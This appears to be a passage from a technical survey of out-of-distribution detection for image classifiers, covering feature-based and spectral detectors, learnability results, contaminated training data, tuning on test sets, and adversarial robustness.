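In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and used dogs as the OOD inputs. The network classified the three training classes with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped almost entirely along the first two principal components.

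Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features, using labelled examples of both, for two ResNets and two vision transformers. Even this classifier could not fully separate ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other categories of ImageNet-21K. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based detector, which is too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. If the ID features filled a ball and the OOD features formed a shell around it, a linear classifier could not fully separate them, but the Mahalanobis distance could. The experiment is good evidence that the features overlap, but it doesn't give a lower bound on the error.

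The softmax and energy scores also miss any OOD input with confident logits, as *CORE* (2026) points out. A residual can detect such an input if the rest of its feature vector is unusual. But in *CORE*'s benchmarks, the performance of feature-based detectors differed most between convolutional networks and transformers.

One remedy for feature collapse is to use features that retain more information. Each layer computes its output from the previous one, so an earlier layer's full output contains at least as much information about whether an input is OOD as a later layer's, but that information is harder to extract. Fang and colleagues applied both of their kernel PCA detectors to features from each of the four blocks of an ImageNet ResNet-50. The table gives average FPR95 in percent.

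| Features taken from | Random features | Nyström |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 80.87 | 80.48 |
| Second block | 79.69 | 79.96 |
| Third block | 72.38 | 61.59 |
| Last block | 48.60 | 38.15 |

Early layers mostly describe local patterns, which vary a lot among ordinary photographs, so the difference between ID and OOD images may be a small part of the total variation. But on Ndiour and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, detection worked better with earlier layers than with the last one.

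Training on more varied data is another way to get richer features. Li and colleagues found that when they used the maximum softmax probability to detect OOD inputs, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. But those networks had already seen the OOD categories during pretraining, so the jump probably overstates how well they would detect new ones. For the largest network tested, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on internet-scale data, the linear classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect.

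### What ID data cannot determine

Even if ID and OOD features differ, a detector has to know which differences matter. If both distributions were known, the best score would be the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)}.$$

Training data provide only the density of ID inputs, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. A detector fitted to ID data alone therefore makes an assumption about the numerator, the density of OOD inputs, even if nobody states it. Chapel and Friguet's optimality result for kernel PCA explicitly requires anomalies to be spread evenly.

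Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with one feature that has mean 0 for ID inputs and mean 2 for OOD inputs, both Gaussian with variance 1. The distance from the true ID mean, $|z|$, has an AUROC of 85.5%. The score $z$, which ignores where the ID data lie and treats larger values as more anomalous, has 92.1%. But the ID data provide no basis for preferring that direction, and if the OOD mean were −2 instead, the AUROC of $z$ would be only 7.9%, while that of $|z|$ would still be 85.5%.

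Li and colleagues applied PCA to ID and OOD features together and kept however many leading components gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the components were specific to the OOD set. For a small vision transformer, 32 components that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which use only ID data, barely improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance for transformers on ImageNet-OOD, and sometimes did worse.

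Which directions are useful also depends on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier improved many detectors on convolutional networks by projecting features onto the principal subspace before scoring them, which discards the residual. But scores based on reconstruction errors and residuals were among the best on fine-tuned vision transformers.

A more accurate description of the ID data also doesn't guarantee better detection. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class in the features of a ResNet-50, with a shared covariance, and then gradually moved that covariance towards the identity matrix. The model's fit to ID test features kept getting worse, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD kept rising. Shrinking the covariance can therefore help even when there is plenty of data to estimate it, and the model's fit to ID data is a poor guide to how much shrinkage to use.

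No detector can be guaranteed to work on all OOD inputs. A detector fitted to a finite sample has to accept some inputs between and around its training points, or it would reject nearly every new ID input. Unless the accepted region happens to match the ID data exactly, it includes places where ID inputs never occur. If all the OOD inputs fall in those places, the detector accepts them all, and its FPR95 is 100%.

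In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study when OOD detection can be learned. They use PAC learning, a theory of when an algorithm can, with high probability, get close to the best possible performance given enough training data. (This Fang is not the author of the kernel PCA papers.) They derive a necessary condition for OOD detection to be learnable and prove that it is not learnable in several settings. They note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

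Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more optimistic conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough for every problem in a class. Non-uniform learnability, roughly speaking, lets the required sample size depend on the problem. Several of the negative results become positive under this weaker requirement, and they give algorithms for every case in which detection is learnable. The impossibility theorems therefore rule out a detector that works for any OOD data, but not one that works under reasonable assumptions.

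Examples of OOD inputs are one way to supply such assumptions, but they may not cover the inputs the detector later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, into the third class, but it often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

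### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues' broader objection is that current detectors do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether the input's features are far from those seen in training, and logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which class to choose.

Logit-based scores can fail when a classifier is unsure about ID images or confident about OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so they can reasonably be given low confidence even though they are ID. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers were as confident on the striped patterns in Textures as on ID images, and the same scores did little better than guessing. Adding the normalised Mahalanobis distance to the maximum softmax probability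 helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

One of their examples also shows the opposite problem, that an input from a different distribution may not need flagging. They tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The OOD inputs were sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and the logit-based scores had FPR95s of 95% to 96%. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may well have answered many of the accepted pairs correctly. The SNLI pairs would be ID under the benchmark definition, which counts an input as OOD only if none of the known classes applies.

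Spectral detectors are prone to false alarms of this kind because they give weight to directions that the classifier ignores. A ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 logits has at least 1,048 independent feature directions that don't affect any logit. If a detector keeps 256 directions and discards 1,792, the discarded subspace must contain at least 792 independent directions that don't affect any logit. Suppose a new camera shifts the features by half a standard deviation along each of these 792 directions. If the discarded coordinates are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the detector will flag about 93% of the new images at a threshold that flags 5% of the old ones. The shift doesn't change any logit, so the classifier makes no additional mistakes.

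The squared error adds up many small changes, so it is very sensitive to a slight shift in all directions but can miss a large shift in only one. If a new camera shifts every image's features by the same amount, re-estimating the mean from a batch of its unlabeled images corrects the shift. Blur is harder to correct because its effect on the features can differ from image to image.

Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a change or cope with it, because the two aims can conflict. On CIFAR-10, they found that outlier exposure improved detection for most OOD sets with new classes. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of the same classes in a different style or with added noise and blur. The network had learned to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of unfamiliar images, including many it could have classified.

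A residual is also a poor choice for catching ordinary classification errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on softmax probabilities were best at detecting misclassified ID images, for both convolutional networks and transformers. They also cite a medical-imaging benchmark in which no score beat the maximum softmax probability across all sources of failure.

The best reply to this critique is that an alarm about an unfamiliar input can be useful even if the classifier's answer turns out to be right. When a hospital replaces a scanner, the classifier's accuracy on the old images is no longer good evidence that it works on the new ones. In factories, where the Q statistic originated, an alarm prompts someone to inspect the process and doesn't necessarily mean that the product is defective. This defence works only if someone can investigate the alarms, so it doesn't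 justify using a residual to reject inputs automatically. It also doesn't help with OOD inputs that the detector misses because their features are ordinary.

### Contaminated training data

PCA assumes that the training data are clean. An outlier's effect on the covariance matrix grows with the square of its distance from the mean, so one bad example can change the principal subspace. Among 1,000 training points, an outlier at distance 40 adds about $40^2 / 1000 = 1.6$ to the variance along its direction.

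Suppose the 999 ordinary points have variances 4, 1 and 0.1 along three axes and the outlier lies on the third axis. The outlier raises the variance along that axis from 0.1 to about 1.7, so a detector that keeps two directions keeps the first and third instead of the first and second. The error for the input (0, 0, 5), which is nearly 16 standard deviations from the mean of the ordinary points, falls from 5 to 0. The average squared error for ordinary inputs rises from 0.1 to 1, which makes them harder to accept.

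The Mahalanobis distance deteriorates more gradually. The squared distance of (0, 0, 5) drops from 250 to about 15, which is still above the threshold of 7.8 for three Gaussian features. For (0, 0, 1.5) it drops from 22.5 to 1.3, so the detector accepts an input it should have flagged.

Robust PCA reduces the influence of such points. Ordinary PCA minimizes the sum of squared errors, and squaring makes the outlier's error very large if the subspace leaves it out, so the subspace includes it. If the ordinary points are Gaussian, minimizing the sum of unsquared errors in this example gives a subspace that leaves the outlier out.

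| Directions kept | Sum of squared errors | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1,700 | 292 |
| First and third | 999 | 797 |

A common form of robust PCA splits the matrix of centred training features into two parts, $X = L + S$, and minimises

$$\lVert L \rVert_* + \lambda \sum_i \lVert s_i \rVert,$$

where $\lVert L \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$, and $s_i$ is the $i$-th row of $S$. The first term favours a matrix $L$ with few directions. The second favours an $S$ in which most rows are exactly zero, so only a few training examples count as outliers. The detector then takes its principal subspace from $L$. Another version adds up the absolute values of the individual entries of $S$, which suits data with scattered faulty measurements better than data with whole examples that don't belong.

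Robust PCA takes more computation than ordinary PCA, because the usual algorithms compute many singular value decompositions instead of one, and it requires choosing $\lambda$. It also can't distinguish a mistake from a rare but legitimate kind of input. If it treats the few images of an uncommon dog breed as outliers, the detector will tend to flag that breed later. A large group of similar bad images can also look just like another class.

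Several detectors already limit how much a single training example can shift the subspace. CoP scales features to unit length, so an example can't gain influence through its length. Two points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart, so one example in 1,000 can add at most about 0.004 to the variance along any direction. The same limit applies to the Gaussian kernel, which maps every input to a vector of length one. With either method, many similar outliers can still shift the subspace.

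Large datasets are also less sensitive to single outliers. With ImageNet-1K's 1.28 million images, one example would have to be about 1,130 from the mean to add 1 to the variance in a direction, whereas Guan and colleagues' figures imply a typical distance of about 20. Repeated errors are a bigger concern. If 0.25% of the images, about 3,200, deviated from the mean by 20 in the same direction, they would add about 1 to the variance in that direction, compared with an average variance of only about 0.19 per direction.

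Spectral detectors can fail when their training data contain anomalies. This problem is well known from computer networks, where engineers used PCA to model normal traffic and flagged unusually large residuals. Ringberg, Soule, Rexford and Diot (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, examined a week of measurements from each of two large research networks. They found that a large anomaly could contaminate the subspace meant to describe normal traffic, and that small changes in the number of components greatly changed the false alarm rate. Someone able to add to the training data could also shift the subspace deliberately.

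### Settings chosen on the test data

Choosing a detector's settings by its results on the test OOD sets makes the detector look better than it is. Suppose ten settings would perform equally well over all the OOD data a detector might meet, but their average FPR95 over four test sets varies with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the ten will then look about three points better than it really is. Adding more images from the same four sets wouldn't fix this, because the chosen setting would still be one that happens to suit those sets.

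The main papers differ in how exposed they are to this problem. In the NECO and EigenScore papers, settings were chosen separately for each OOD dataset. Fang and colleagues do not describe a separate OOD set for choosing the rank, width and number of random features of their kernel detectors.

Some evidence suggests that the width was not tuned very closely to the test data. The Gaussian-process kernel, fitted to ID labels alone, beat the width set by hand. No other width could have done so if the hand-set width had been the best one for the test sets. The comparison is not conclusive, because the learned kernel may have had more parameters than a single width, and the rank may also have changed.

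Fang and colleagues' choice of landmarks is probably a smaller concern. Using the least confident training images beat random selection by almost 12 points, and picking the best of only three options is unlikely to produce a gap that large by chance. Much smaller differences, such as the one-point lead of random features over linear PCA when combined with ReAct, could easily come from the choice of settings.

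Choosing settings from ID data alone does not have to make detection much worse. Janiak and colleagues report that their rule for scaling feature lengths works nearly as well as choosing the scaling with OOD data. A fixed rule, such as keeping 90% of the variance, is even simpler, but someone has to choose it before looking at the test results.

The choice of detector is itself a setting. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier try to choose detectors for a new network without OOD data from that network, using eight measurements of how far its training features have collapsed. For each detector, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts from these measurements whether the detector will be among the best. They trained these regressions on results from one convolutional architecture, VGG-13, and applied them to another, ResNet-18, to obtain a shortlist for each network.

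Regret is the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available, measured with a score that reflects how many wrong answers a detector lets through. The shortlists reduced average regret by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single detector. This comparison favours the shortlists because each is scored by its best detector. A user without OOD data would not know which detector that is, and adding detectors to a shortlist can only lower its regret. The collapse measurements are useful for ruling out poor detectors, but the reduction in regret doesn't show how well a user would do with one detector from the list.

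### Adversarial inputs

Early PCA-based detectors of adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to mislead a classifier, failed against attackers who knew about them. Good results on the usual OOD benchmarks are no evidence of better protection, because those benchmarks contain no images altered to evade a detector. Fang and colleagues, for example, test their kernel PCA detectors only on images without such alterations.

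Making the classifier more robust doesn't necessarily improve OOD detection either. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a study in which Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The average AUROC on ordinary OOD images was lower for networks trained to resist adversarial changes than for the network trained with the original method.
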